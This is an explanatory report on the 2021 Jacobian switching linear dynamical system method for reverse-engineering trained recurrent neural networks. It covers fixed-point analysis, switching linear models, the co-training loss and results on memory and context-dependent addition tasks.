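# Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems: Smith, Linderman and Sussillo's 2021 method for understanding recurrent neural networks

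## How recurrent networks were analysed through fixed points, 2013 to 2020

The Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS) is a model for understanding how a trained recurrent neural network carries out its task. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) trained a recurrent network alongside a simpler model that switches between linear approximations of it, so that researchers could learn about the network by studying the simpler model. The method combines the earlier analysis of recurrent networks through fixed points, which David Sussillo helped to start, with switching linear dynamical systems, on which Scott Linderman had worked for years.

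A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time. Its internal state, a list of numbers with one entry per unit, carries information from earlier steps to later ones. Engineers have used RNNs to recognise speech and judge the sentiment of text, and neuroscientists use them to model recorded brain activity. Training adjusts the connections until the outputs are right, but it doesn't show how the network produces them. Because hundreds of units feed into one another, the activity of any single unit usually explains little.

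### Fixed points and the linear picture around them

An RNN is an update rule,

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the input. The state space is the space of all values the state can take, and a run of the network traces a path through it. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged under a constant input $u^*$, so that $h^* = F(h^*, u^*)$. A slow point is a state that the update changes only very little. Both belong to a particular input: with another $u^*$ the fixed points may move or disappear.

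Close to a fixed point even a complicated $F$ behaves almost like a linear system, and linear systems are easy to take apart. Linearisation replaces the update by its first-order Taylor expansion:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J_h\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_u\,(u_t - u^*).$$

Here $J_h$ is the recurrent Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the effect of a small change in unit $j$ on the next value of unit $i$. The input Jacobian $J_u$ holds the derivatives with respect to the input. Both are evaluated at $(h^*, u^*)$, so every fixed point has its own pair. At a slow point, the equation also has a constant drift term, usually too small to matter over the length of a task.

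The eigenvectors of $J_h$ are the directions along which the matrix only rescales a displacement from the fixed point, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor per step. The displacement shrinks if $|\lambda| < 1$, keeps its size if $|\lambda| = 1$, and grows until the state leaves the neighbourhood if $|\lambda| > 1$. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add a rotation. A fixed point is an attractor if all its eigenvalues have $|\lambda| < 1$, and a saddle if states approach it along some directions and move away along others.

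Marginally stable points, which have one or more eigenvalues close to 1, matter most for memory. A row of them forms a line attractor, along which a network can store a continuous quantity. Inputs move the state along the line, and it does not return when they stop. For an eigenvalue $\lambda$, the time constant $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$ measures how long a displacement lasts, in steps. It is about one and a half steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and about a thousand for 0.999.

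### The search procedure

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012), published in *Neural Computation* in 2013, turned these textbook ideas into a procedure for analysing trained networks. The difficulty was finding all the relevant fixed points. Running a network until it settles leads to attractors, and running it backwards leads to points that repel in every direction, but neither method finds saddles, which proved to be important. Sussillo and Barak therefore treated the search as an optimisation problem. They worked in continuous time, where the border between fading and growing is an eigenvalue with a real part of 0 instead of a size of 1. For a network that updates in steps, the procedure is as follows.

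1. Run the trained network on its task and take a random sample of the states it visits.
2. From each sampled state, hold the input at $u^*$, leave the weights alone, and adjust $h$ to minimise $\|h - F(h, u^*)\|^2$. A value of zero marks a fixed point and a very small value marks a slow point.
3. Linearise the network at each point found.
4. Read the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and work out from them what each point contributes to the task.

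The sampling in step 1 keeps the search near states relevant to the task. Pollock (2020), in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, a tutorial given at MIT, warned that the search easily finds distant fixed points in state space that are irrelevant to the task. Researchers also start from many states because the function in step 2 has many local minima. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, started from 10,000 states.

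The cutoff for calling a point slow is a matter of judgement. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo required the leftover movement at the point to be much smaller than the movement that the recurrent Jacobian accounts for. Sussillo and Barak chose one of their cutoffs as a compromise, since a stricter cutoff gives better linear approximations but fewer points to cover the region. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) criticises the method partly because such thresholds are subjective.

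Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a three-bit memory. A network of 1,000 units received brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep outputting the sign of the last pulse on each. A search from 600 starting states found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three signs. Saddles with a single unstable direction lay between them, and two further points had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To check that the saddles played a role in switching between memories, Sussillo and Barak took one transition and raised the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. The network's path came closer and closer to a saddle and then, past a certain pulse strength, crossed to the other memory. Nobody had designed the network to have this structure, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them.

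A second network, of 200 units, produced sine waves at any of 51 frequencies, which a constant input selected. The search for fixed points had to include this input, because they did not exist without it. The rotation frequency given by the unstable eigenvalues agreed closely with the frequency of the wave, even though the network's state circled far from the fixed points, where linearisation was not guaranteed to explain its behaviour. This agreement is better evidence for the approach than the result from the memory task, where one would expect fixed points anyway.

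In 2018 Matthew Golub and Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, a TensorFlow toolbox that automates the search for fixed points. The user supplies a trained network and a set of starting states, and the toolbox returns the fixed points with their Jacobians and eigenvalues. Sussillo had therefore helped create both the method and its software before the 2021 paper. That paper corrects problems in how fixed points are found and then used, but still treats them as the right thing to look for.

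That premise had done well on a task outside neuroscience. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained several kinds of RNN to label reviews as positive or negative and found about 500 approximate fixed points in each, strung out along a curve. In the linear picture, the effect of a single word $u$ on the state $k$ steps later is

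$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, \ell_a^{\top} J_u\, u,$$

where $r_a$ and $\ell_a$ are the right and left eigenvectors that belong to $\lambda_a$. The left eigenvector determines how much of the word enters a given mode, and the right eigenvector is the direction in which the state then moves. For the slowest mode, positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, neutral words gave values near zero, and the movement ran along the curve of fixed points. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, this mode lasted on the order of a thousand words and the next two about a hundred, against an average review of roughly 175 words. The network was, in the main, keeping a running count of good and bad words.

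### Three faults

Smith and colleagues named three faults in fixed-point analysis. It needs a separate numerical search after training. The search finds a set of points but gives no rule for deciding which point's linearisation applies to a given state. Errors also build up when the linear system runs forward on its own output.

The first of these is mostly an inconvenience. The other two are more serious, and a network with one unit can show both. The following example was invented for this report. The network's update is $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, with no input, and it has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.9575. The slope of the update, which for one unit is the whole Jacobian, is 2 at 0 and about 0.166 at the outer points, so 0 repels nearby states and the outer points attract them. If the state starts at 0.4, the nearest fixed point is 0, and the linear approximation there doubles the state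 at every step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True network | 0.664 | 0.869 | 0.940 |
| Linearised at 0 throughout | 0.800 | 1.600 | 3.200 |
| Linearised at 0.9575 throughout | 0.865 | 0.942 | 0.955 |
| Linearised at the nearest fixed point, chosen anew each step | 0.800 | 0.931 | 0.953 |

The doubling system is tolerable for one step, but after two it predicts a state above 1, which is impossible for a hyperbolic tangent. Linearisation at 0.9575 does worse on the first step and far better on the rest. The nearest fixed point does not always give the better prediction. At a state of 0.45, the nearest fixed point is still 0, and linearisation there predicts a next state of 0.900. Linearisation at 0.9575 predicts 0.873, which is closer to the true value of 0.716, though neither prediction is good.

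Choosing the point again at each step keeps the approximation accurate here, but only because the state is soon drawn to an attractor that shrinks any error about sixfold per step. A line attractor barely shrinks errors along the line, because the eigenvalue in that direction is close to 1. An error made at one step is still there a hundred steps later, and the later errors add to it.

The sentiment networks had this structure, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran into the problem. Their linear approximation around the nearest fixed point was off by around 10 per cent over a single step from the true previous state. Over many steps the errors accumulated, the linearised path diverged from the true one, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained on the task from scratch came within about 3 per cent of the full network, so the poor performance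 came from the approximation and not from a limit of linear dynamics. Researchers could still test one-step-ahead prediction, in which each step starts from the true previous state and errors cannot accumulate, but this easier test does not show whether the linear pieces together would reproduce the network's behaviour.

Sussillo and Barak had already tested switching between linearisations over many steps in 2013. They trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, each between −1 and 1. The network held the two values on an approximate plane of slow points. They collected 2,000 of these points and ran a linear system forward for 20 seconds of simulated time, always using the point closest to the current state. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the newest pulse and 0.074 for the one before it, or typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27. On a scale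 from −1 to 1, the first error is fairly small, but the second is not negligible. The test was also easier than it looks, because the full network had already processed the pulse before the linear system took over. Compared with the 2021 method, this approach lacked a way to make the linearisations fit the network well enough, and a better reason for choosing a point than its closeness to the current state.

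### Switching linear dynamical systems

Statisticians had come to a similar construction from the other side, starting with recorded data whose equations nobody knew. A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) describes a complicated time series as a succession of stretches, each with simple linear dynamics. Besides the continuous state $h_t$ it has a discrete state $z_t$, a label from 1 to $K$ for the regime in force at step $t$:

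$$h_t = A^{(z_t)} h_{t-1} + V^{(z_t)} u_t + b^{(z_t)} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q^{(z_t)}).$$

Each regime has its own dynamics matrix $A$, input matrix $V$, constant $b$ and noise covariance $Q$. In the basic model, the regime label follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each next regime depends only on the current regime. The model therefore cannot learn that the regime changes whenever the continuous state enters a certain region.

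Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, removed this restriction by letting the probabilities of the next regime depend on the continuous state through a logistic regression. The regression divides the state space into regions with flat boundaries, and each region tends to have its own linear dynamics. The idea had a forerunner in David Barber's 2006 work, from which it also takes the name augmented SLDS, as Nassar, Linderman and colleagues (2018) note in *Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling*. The 2016 paper's main technical contribution was a fast way to fit the model.

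Their demonstration used artificial data in which a point travels around an oval track under four linear regimes. The recurrent model recovered the four regimes from 10,000 time steps of noisy observations, and when run on its own it produced laps of the track. Samples from a standard SLDS looked nothing like the track, because its regimes lasted for random lengths of time, whether or not the point had reached the bend.

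In both versions, the user must choose the number of regimes, $K$, in advance. The model misses part of the dynamics if $K is too small and becomes hard to interpret if $K$ is too large. Each regime also adds its own parameters. With a 100-dimensional state, the matrix $A$ alone adds 10,000 numbers per regime. People usually fit the model with several values of $K$ and compare the results. The standard model has this limitation, but in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2010) had already built a variant that infers the number of regimes from the data.

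Hard switches can make a fitted recurrent SLDS flip back and forth between regimes when the state is near a boundary, as Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*. The resulting oscillation comes from the model, not the data. A finite set of regimes is also an awkward fit for a curved line attractor, because the right linearisation changes gradually along it.

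The SLDS equation resembles that of the linearised RNN. The label $z_t$ selects the matrices $A$ and $V$ in the SLDS, much as the fixed point $h^*$ selects the two Jacobians in the RNN. Smith and colleagues built on this correspondence. A fixed point can lie anywhere in state space, so it can serve as a label with a continuous range of values. Its matrices come from the network's own weights, so no new parameters are needed for each regime. The recurrent SLDS also supplied a model for the missing rule, since its current state determines which linear system comes next.

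## The 2021 model: a switching linear system trained alongside the network

Smith and colleagues reasoned that linearisations around fixed points would reproduce a network accurately if every state had a fixed point nearby and one knew which point to use. Training a network only on its task guarantees neither condition, so they trained the RNN together with a switching linear model built from its Jacobians and a small network that outputs the point to linearise around.

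### Deriving the update

The Taylor expansion of the RNN's update works around any state $e^*$ and input $u^*$:

$$F(h, u) = F(e^*, u^*) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(h - e^*) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(u - u^*) + r,$$

where $r$ collects the second-order and higher terms. At a true fixed point $F(e^*, u^*) = e^*$. Making that replacement and dropping $r$ gives the JSLDS update:

$$a_t - e^*_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(e^*_t, u^*)\,(a_{t-1} - e^*_t) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(e^*_t, u^*)\,(u_t - u^*).$$

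Here $a_t$ is the JSLDS's state, which has as many dimensions as the RNN's state $h_t$, and $e^*_t$ is the expansion point, which may change at every step. The JSLDS computes each state from its own previous state $a_{t-1}$, not the RNN's, so errors at one step carry over to the next.

The update puts $e^*_t$ in the place of $F(e^*_t, u^*)$ whether or not the expansion point is really fixed. If the RNN and the JSLDS start a step from the same state, they end it apart by

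$$F(a_{t-1}, u_t) - a_t = \big[F(e^*_t, u^*) - e^*_t\big] + r_t.$$

The bracket is the distance the RNN would move if it started at the expansion point. The remainder $r_t$ comes from the curvature of $F$ and grows roughly with the square of the distance from the expansion point. A good expansion point is therefore nearly still and close to the current state, but a network may not have such a point. Sussillo and Barak faced the same trade-off at slow points, where they required the linear term to outweigh both the constant and the second-order term. This condition holds only in a ring-shaped region around the point, because the constant dominates closer in and the second-order term dominates further out.

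Keeping $F(e^*_t, u^*)$ in the update would remove the bracketed error but also make the choice of expansion point meaningless. One could expand around the current state and reproduce the RNN exactly whenever $u_t = u^*$, without learning anything about its dynamics. In the JSLDS, the same choice leaves the state unchanged except for the effect of the input.

Even a small bracketed term matters in a memory task, because its effect accumulates. If the RNN drifts by 0.01 per step along a line attractor while the JSLDS treats the points there as fixed, the two states are 0.25 apart after 25 steps, the length of a trial in the 2021 paper's two artificial tasks.

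### Choosing the expansion point

The expansion network $E$ has its own parameters $\phi$ and takes the current JSLDS state:

$$e^*_t = E(a_{t-1}; \phi).$$

In all three experiments, $E$ was a two-layer perceptron, a plain feedforward network, with hyperbolic tangent units and layers as wide as the RNN's state (100 or 128 units). Because $E$ is a function, every state has exactly one expansion point, so researchers don't have to choose among the results of a search. This dependence on the state plays the same role as logistic regression in the recurrent SLDS.

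The expansion network $E$ does not receive the input. If a task has two contexts with different fixed points, $E$ can return different points for them only if the state encodes the context. Smith and colleagues mention designs in which $E$ also receives the previous expansion point, the current input, or both, but leave them to future work.

The user chooses the reference input $u^*$, since a fixed point is defined only for a given input. Smith and colleagues generally set it to zero, the average input in their examples. For the task with a constant context cue, they set the entries for the cue to its value on that trial and the entries for the fluctuating inputs to zero. The cue's entries in $u_t - u^*$ are then zero, so the cue affects the JSLDS only through the Jacobians.

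For a given state, the model's update is linear in the input, which restricts the tasks the model can perform. One example is a three-bit memory task in which each channel has a single input that pulses to +1 or −1. When a channel already stores +1, another +1 pulse should do nothing and a −1 pulse should flip it. A linear response cannot do this because pulses of opposite sign have equal and opposite effects, so if the +1 pulse does nothing, the −1 pulse does nothing either. Smith and colleagues gave each channel two input lines, one per sign, so that the models would not have to act nonlinearly on the input. Giving the expansion network the input could in principle lift the restriction.

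### The one-unit network again

Suppose that, for the invented network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, $E$ returns the upper fixed point, 0.9575, for every positive state. The JSLDS update for positive states is then

$$a_t = 0.9575 + 0.166\,(a_{t-1} - 0.9575).$$

From 0.4, the JSLDS moves to 0.865, 0.942 and 0.955, the same path as the earlier linearisation at 0.9575 throughout. Its gap to the RNN's state shrinks from 0.201 to 0.073 and then 0.015, and it settles at the right point. Its first step is less accurate than linearisation at the nearest fixed point, 0, which gave 0.800. The expansion point is a fixed point here, so all the error on that step comes from curvature.

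A real expansion network could not follow this rule exactly, because returning −0.9575 for negative states requires a jump at zero, and a perceptron with hyperbolic tangent units is continuous. For some states near zero, the network would return points between the two values, most of which are not fixed points of the RNN. Training penalises such points only at states the JSLDS visits, so expansion points for unvisited states need checking before use.

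### The training loss

Smith and colleagues trained the RNN's parameters $\theta$ and the expansion network's parameters $\phi$ on one combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \lambda_{\text{RNN}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNN}} + \lambda_{\text{JSLDS}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSLDS}} + \lambda_e R_e + \lambda_a R_a,$$

$$R_e = \sum_t \|e^*_t - F(e^*_t, u^*)\|^2, \qquad R_a = \sum_t \|a_t - h_t\|^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNN}}$ is the RNN's task loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSLDS}}$ is the task loss of the JSLDS, whose states pass through the same output function. The agreement penalty $R_a$ weights errors in all directions of state space equally, but errors in some directions affect the output much more than errors in others. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSLDS}}$ adds a penalty for the errors that make the output worse.

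The fixed-point penalty $R_e$ is the squared size of the bracket in the one-step error. The older search minimised the same quantity but kept the network's weights fixed. Here, training can reduce $R_e$ either by changing $\phi$ so that $E$ returns a point where the RNN's state moves less, or by changing $\theta$ so that the state moves less at the point $E$ already returns.

Minimising $R_a$ also changes both models, moving the JSLDS towards the RNN and the RNN towards dynamics that a JSLDS can approximate. Because the JSLDS runs on its own earlier states, $R_a$ includes the accumulated error that one-step-ahead prediction leaves out. Training doesn't penalise the curvature term directly, but the term contributes to $R_a$, so training favours an RNN whose first-order terms account for most of its dynamics.

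The weights hardly varied between the three experiments, which used a three-bit memory task, a task in which a cue selects which of two noisy inputs to add up, and recordings of neurons in a monkey making reaching movements.

| | $\lambda_{\text{RNN}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{JSLDS}}$ | $\lambda_e$ | $\lambda_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | 3 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Context-dependent addition | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
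| Monkey recordings | 1 | 1 | 100 | 20 |

Smith and colleagues gave $R_e$ the largest weight because expansion points that are not fixed or slow would defeat the purpose of the method. In the one-unit network, for example, an expansion point of about 0.786 reproduces the RNN's next state exactly from a state of 0.4, because the two parts of the one-step error cancel. But the RNN moves 0.786 to 0.917, so the point is far from fixed, and a model that expanded there would give a false account of the network despite its perfect prediction.

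The weights determine how far training goes in that direction. If we hold the one-unit RNN constant and count only the two penalties on this single step, the expansion point that minimizes their weighted sum is about 0.84 with equal weights. With weights of 100 on $R_e$ and 10 on $R_a$, it is about 0.93, much closer to the fixed point at 0.9575. The weights in the table don't rank the four terms by importance, because the terms naturally differ in size.

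Smith and colleagues advise setting $\lambda_a$ large enough to keep the two states close, though in some tasks this has to be balanced against the task losses. They found the weights fairly easy to choose. On the memory task, tripling the weight on the RNN's task loss slightly improved both the RNN and the JSLDS.

They also suggest two settings that are more extreme than those used in the three experiments. Setting $\lambda_{\text{RNN}} = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{JSLDS}} = 0$ would be meant to make the RNN more interpretable, without compromising the two penalties to improve the JSLDS's own task performance. Setting $\lambda_{\text{RNN}} = 0$ and $\lambda_{\text{JSLDS}} = 1$ would be meant to produce a standalone switching linear model, with the RNN mainly a compact way to store its matrices.

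Each training step computes the whole loss and updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ together by backpropagation through time, the standard way to train RNNs. Smith and colleagues see some similarity to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, usually in alternation. Co-training does not alternate, and the RNN and the JSLDS share $\theta$. After training, each system can perform the task on its own.

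### Comparison with an ordinary SLDS

Collecting terms puts the JSLDS update in the form of an SLDS without noise:

$$a_t = A\,a_{t-1} + V u_t + b, \qquad A = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}, \quad V = \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}, \quad b = (I - A)\,e^*_t - V u^*,$$

with both Jacobians taken at $(e^*_t, u^*)$. An ordinary SLDS has to learn $A$, $V$ and $b$ separately for each regime, whereas in the JSLDS they all follow from the expansion point and the RNN's weights.

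In a simple RNN with the update $\tanh(Wh + Bu + c)$, row $i$ of the recurrent Jacobian at a fixed point $e^*$ is row $i$ of $W$ multiplied by $1 - (e^*_i)^2$. Every regime therefore uses the same weight matrix, with the rows of strongly active units scaled down. Sharing the matrix saves parameters, but the regimes cannot differ freely the way they can in an SLDS. The expansion network adds a fixed number of parameters, however many expansion points the model uses. With a 100-dimensional state, two full layers with biases have 20,200 parameters, about as many as the $A$ matrices of two SLDS regimes.

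The expansion point can also vary continuously, so the linear system can change gradually along a curved line attractor. Training determines how many distinct linear systems the model uses, so the user does not set the number of regimes. Hu and colleagues later obtained smooth changes by blending the linear regimes of an SLDS where they meet. Their model still needs a preset number of regimes, and its memory use grows so steeply with the number of state dimensions that fitting more than about three is difficult. Unlike the JSLDS, however, it gives a measure of uncertainty about the dynamics.

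The main drawback of the JSLDS is that it lacks a probabilistic form. An SLDS has noise in its equations, so it assigns probabilities to sequences of data. This let Linderman and colleagues handle a missing observation in their recurrent version by leaving out its term. The JSLDS produces a single path from a given starting state and input, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is not easy to formulate stochastically.

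Some probabilistic models include explicit fixed points. In *Learning interpretable continuous-time models of latent stochastic dynamical systems*, Duncker, Bohner and colleagues (2019) described unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They conditioned it on fixed points and Jacobians, which the model learns as parameters. Hu and colleagues noted that the fitted dynamics can contain fixed points beyond those the model learns as parameters.

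*Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (Rosinski, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same device in a model that needs no explicit assumption about the noise in the recordings. On simulated data from a damped oscillator, the model recovered the saddle at the origin and the attractors on either side. Both models infer dynamics from data and do not give a linear account of a particular trained RNN, so they do not replace the JSLDS for that purpose.

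### What a user can read off

After training, $E$ maps any state to its expansion point without a search. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian at that point have the same meaning as in the older analysis. Smith and colleagues call the leading left eigenvectors selection vectors.

The other Jacobian gives the effect of a particular input. Smith and colleagues call the product $\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(e^*_t, u^*)(u_t - u^*)$ the effective input, which is what $u_t$ contributes to the state update at that expansion point. The dot product of the effective input with a selection vector shows whether the input enters a slow mode. Multiplying the effective input by the readout matrix gives its immediate effect on the output. The same input can have a large effect at one expansion point and none at another.

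Two quantities from the loss also serve as checks. On trials held out of training, $\|e^*_t - F(e^*_t, u^*)\|$ measures how close the expansion points are to being fixed points, and $\|a_t - h_t\|$ measures how closely the JSLDS follows the RNN. A user can also run the older numerical search on the co-trained RNN and compare the points it finds with those from $E$, as Smith and colleagues did for the three-bit memory.

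## What the three experiments found

Smith and colleagues tested the JSLDS on two artificial tasks whose fixed points earlier studies had mapped, and on recordings from a monkey's motor cortex. On the artificial tasks, they compared it with the older method, applied to an ordinary RNN without co-training.

### The error measure

The comparison uses a relative error taken from Maheswaranathan and colleagues. At each step it is

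$$\frac{\|h_t^{\text{RNN}} - h_t^{\text{lin}}\|}{\|h_t^{\text{RNN}}\|},$$

where $h_t^{\text{RNN}}$ is the state of the RNN and $h_t^{\text{lin}}$ is the state that the linear approximation predicts. An error of 0.1 means that the approximation misses by a tenth of the length of the RNN's state vector. Smith and colleagues averaged this over every step of a batch of held-out trials. They trained each model ten times from different random weights and reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten averages.

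Smith, Linderman and Sussillo gave the JSLDS a harder test than the older method. They ran the JSLDS from the beginning of each trial to the end, but scored the older method on one-step-ahead prediction from the nearest fixed or slow point, because its longer runs soon diverged from the true path. In the invented one-unit network, starting from 0.4, the older method's average error over the first three steps is 0.08. The JSLDS rule from the previous section averages 0.13 over the same steps, partly because its first error carries over into later steps.

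In the real experiments, the JSLDS had much the smaller error despite the harder test:

| | Older method, one step at a time | JSLDS, whole trials |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Context-dependent addition | 0.3854 ± 0.0378 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

This error is about an eighth of the older method's on the memory task and about a fortieth on the other task, though the two methods' errors also come from differently trained networks.

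### Three-bit memory

The task is a faster version of the one Sussillo and Barak used. At each of 25 steps, every channel receives +1, −1 or nothing, with equal probability. The output must change on the same step as the pulse. A stored bit meets an opposing pulse every three steps on average, and all three channels are silent on only one step in 27, so the task tests switching more than long storage. Smith and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a kind of RNN with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep at each step. It had 100 units and a linear readout.

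The older method's error of 0.290 is almost three times the one-step error of the sentiment networks. This is probably partly because the linearisation assumes an input close to zero, whereas this network receives a pulse at almost every step and so has little chance to settle towards a fixed point.

The ordinary GRU learned the familiar solution, with stable fixed points at the corners of a cube and saddles between them. Each corner represents one combination of the three output signs. The co-trained GRU instead used eight marginally stable points, one per corner, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. An eigenvalue of 0.975 has a time constant of about 40 steps, so a displacement in that direction persists for most of a 25-step trial.

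Smith and colleagues then checked this result. The expansion points formed eight small clusters rather than eight exact points, but the points within each cluster had nearly identical eigenvalues and eigenvectors, so the JSLDS in effect used eight linear systems. They also searched the co-trained RNN numerically and found its slowest points in the same eight places. With a looser tolerance, they found additional points between the corners, which were also marginally stable, whereas the ordinary network had saddles there. Training from different random starting weights gave the same solution.

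In the most telling check, co-training started from the weights of an ordinary GRU that had already learned the task. The saddles disappeared, the eight marginally stable points emerged, and the error fell just as it had before. Co-training can therefore move a network away from a solution that already works, as well as steer a fresh network towards one of several solutions. Smith and colleagues suggest thinking of co-training as making the stable corners less stable and the unstable saddles more stable.

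The co-trained network might cope less well with noise, because a marginally stable corner lets a small disturbance persist in some directions, whereas a stable one pulls the state back. Smith and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that the more linear structure could improve robustness and performance on new data, and say larger studies are needed to find out.

### How the network selects the pulses that flip a bit

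Smith and colleagues looked at the selection vectors, the leading left eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian, to see how the co-trained network ignores pulses that repeat a stored sign and responds to pulses that reverse it.

There are six possible pulses, one for each input line. The reference input is zero here, so the effective input of a pulse is one column of the input Jacobian. For each of the eight clusters, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo multiplied the top nine selection vectors (a 9 × 100 matrix) by the six effective inputs (a 100 × 6 matrix). The resulting 9 × 6 table shows how much of each pulse enters each slow mode.

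At the corner where the network stores −1, +1 and −1, the entries were essentially zero except for a +1 pulse on the first channel, a −1 pulse on the second and a +1 pulse on the third, which are the three pulses that should flip a bit. The other three pulses would only repeat what the network already stores, and they had essentially no effect. The same held at the other seven corners, with a different set of three pulses each time.

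The output also has to change on the same step as the pulse. If the JSLDS is sitting at its expansion point, so that $a_{t-1} = e^*_t$, its update reduces to

$$a_t - e^*_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(e^*_t, u^*)\,(u_t - u^*).$$

The recurrent term vanishes, so the effective input alone must change the output. Multiplying the effective inputs by the readout matrix confirmed that it does. Each pulse that should flip a bit changed the output of its own channel, and the other entries of the product were close to zero.

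A value near zero in these tables could mean that the network barely reacts to the pulse, or that it reacts in a direction that neither the selection vectors nor the readout picks up, and the products alone don't show which.

### Context-dependent addition

The second task comes from a neuroscience study, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013). Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques to watch a display of moving coloured dots. A cue on each trial indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The recordings suggested that irrelevant motion information still reached the prefrontal cortex, the area that makes the decision, in both monkeys, rather than being filtered out earlier. The same was true of irrelevant colour information in one monkey. Strong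 irrelevant motion moved the population's activity further along a "motion" direction than moderate relevant motion did, yet it hardly affected the choice.

To find a mechanism that could do this, Mante and colleagues trained an RNN on a similar task and searched for its fixed points. The points formed two approximate line attractors, one for each context, and only one existed at a time. Evidence for the relevant feature moved the state along the line. A brief pulse of irrelevant evidence at first moved the state about as far along the line as a relevant pulse would have, but the network's dynamics then undid the movement.

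The linear formula for the effect of a word in the sentiment networks explains why. Suppose that the slowest mode has an eigenvalue of 1, with a right eigenvector $r$ along the line attractor and a left eigenvector $s$, scaled so that $s^\top r = 1$. Once the other modes have faded, a pulse with effective input $i$ has moved the state by

$$(s^\top i)\, r.$$

*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, a later study of how brains choose between sources of evidence, uses the same dot product to describe the net effect of a pulse. The net effect depends on how much the pulse overlaps with the selection vector $s$, and this overlap can differ greatly from how far the pulse initially moves the state along $r$.

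A system with two units, again invented, shows the difference. Let

$$J_h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The line attractor lies along $r = (1, 0)$ and the selection vector is $s = (1, -1)$. Both pulses below push the state one unit along the line, but the state ends up in a different place after each.

| | At the pulse | One step later | Two steps later | In the long run |
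|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion pulse | (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.75, −0.25) | (2, 0) |
| Colour pulse | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0) |

The colour pulse is at right angles to $s$ and has no lasting effect, while the effect of the motion pulse doubles. If a context cue changes the −0.5 in the matrix to +0.5, the selection vector becomes (1, 1) and the two pulses swap roles. The line attractor and the inputs stay the same.

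Smith and colleagues gave a plain RNN of 128 units, without gates, a version of this task. The network received two streams of random numbers for 25 steps, along with a constant cue, and at every step it had to output the running total of the stream that the cue selected. Mante and colleagues had asked only for a final answer of +1 or −1. The noise was heavy even in the strongest test trials, where the numbers averaged 0.04 per step with a standard deviation of 0.125. After 25 steps, the expected total in those trials was 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. In the weakest trials, the expected total was only about 0.2.

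The co-trained network solved the task as the earlier work predicted. In each context, one mode with an eigenvalue of 1 added up the input, and the other modes decayed quickly. The expansion points formed two lines, one per context. The selection vectors overlapped strongly with the relevant input and were almost at right angles to the irrelevant one. Smith and colleagues also plotted the JSLDS's states along the line attractor and the two input directions. The relevant stream moved the state along the line in proportion to its strength, while the strength of the irrelevant stream did not affect the direction of the choice.

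An ordinary RNN without co-training reached basically the same solution. Its eigenvalues tended to have larger imaginary parts, so its activity rotated more as it decayed, but its top eigenvalue was still 1 and its fixed points again formed two lines. On this task, a researcher using the older method would still have drawn the right conclusion about the mechanism, despite an error of 0.3854. The JSLDS adds a linear model that can run through a whole trial with an error below 1 per cent, which is much stronger evidence that the mechanism explains what the co-trained network does.

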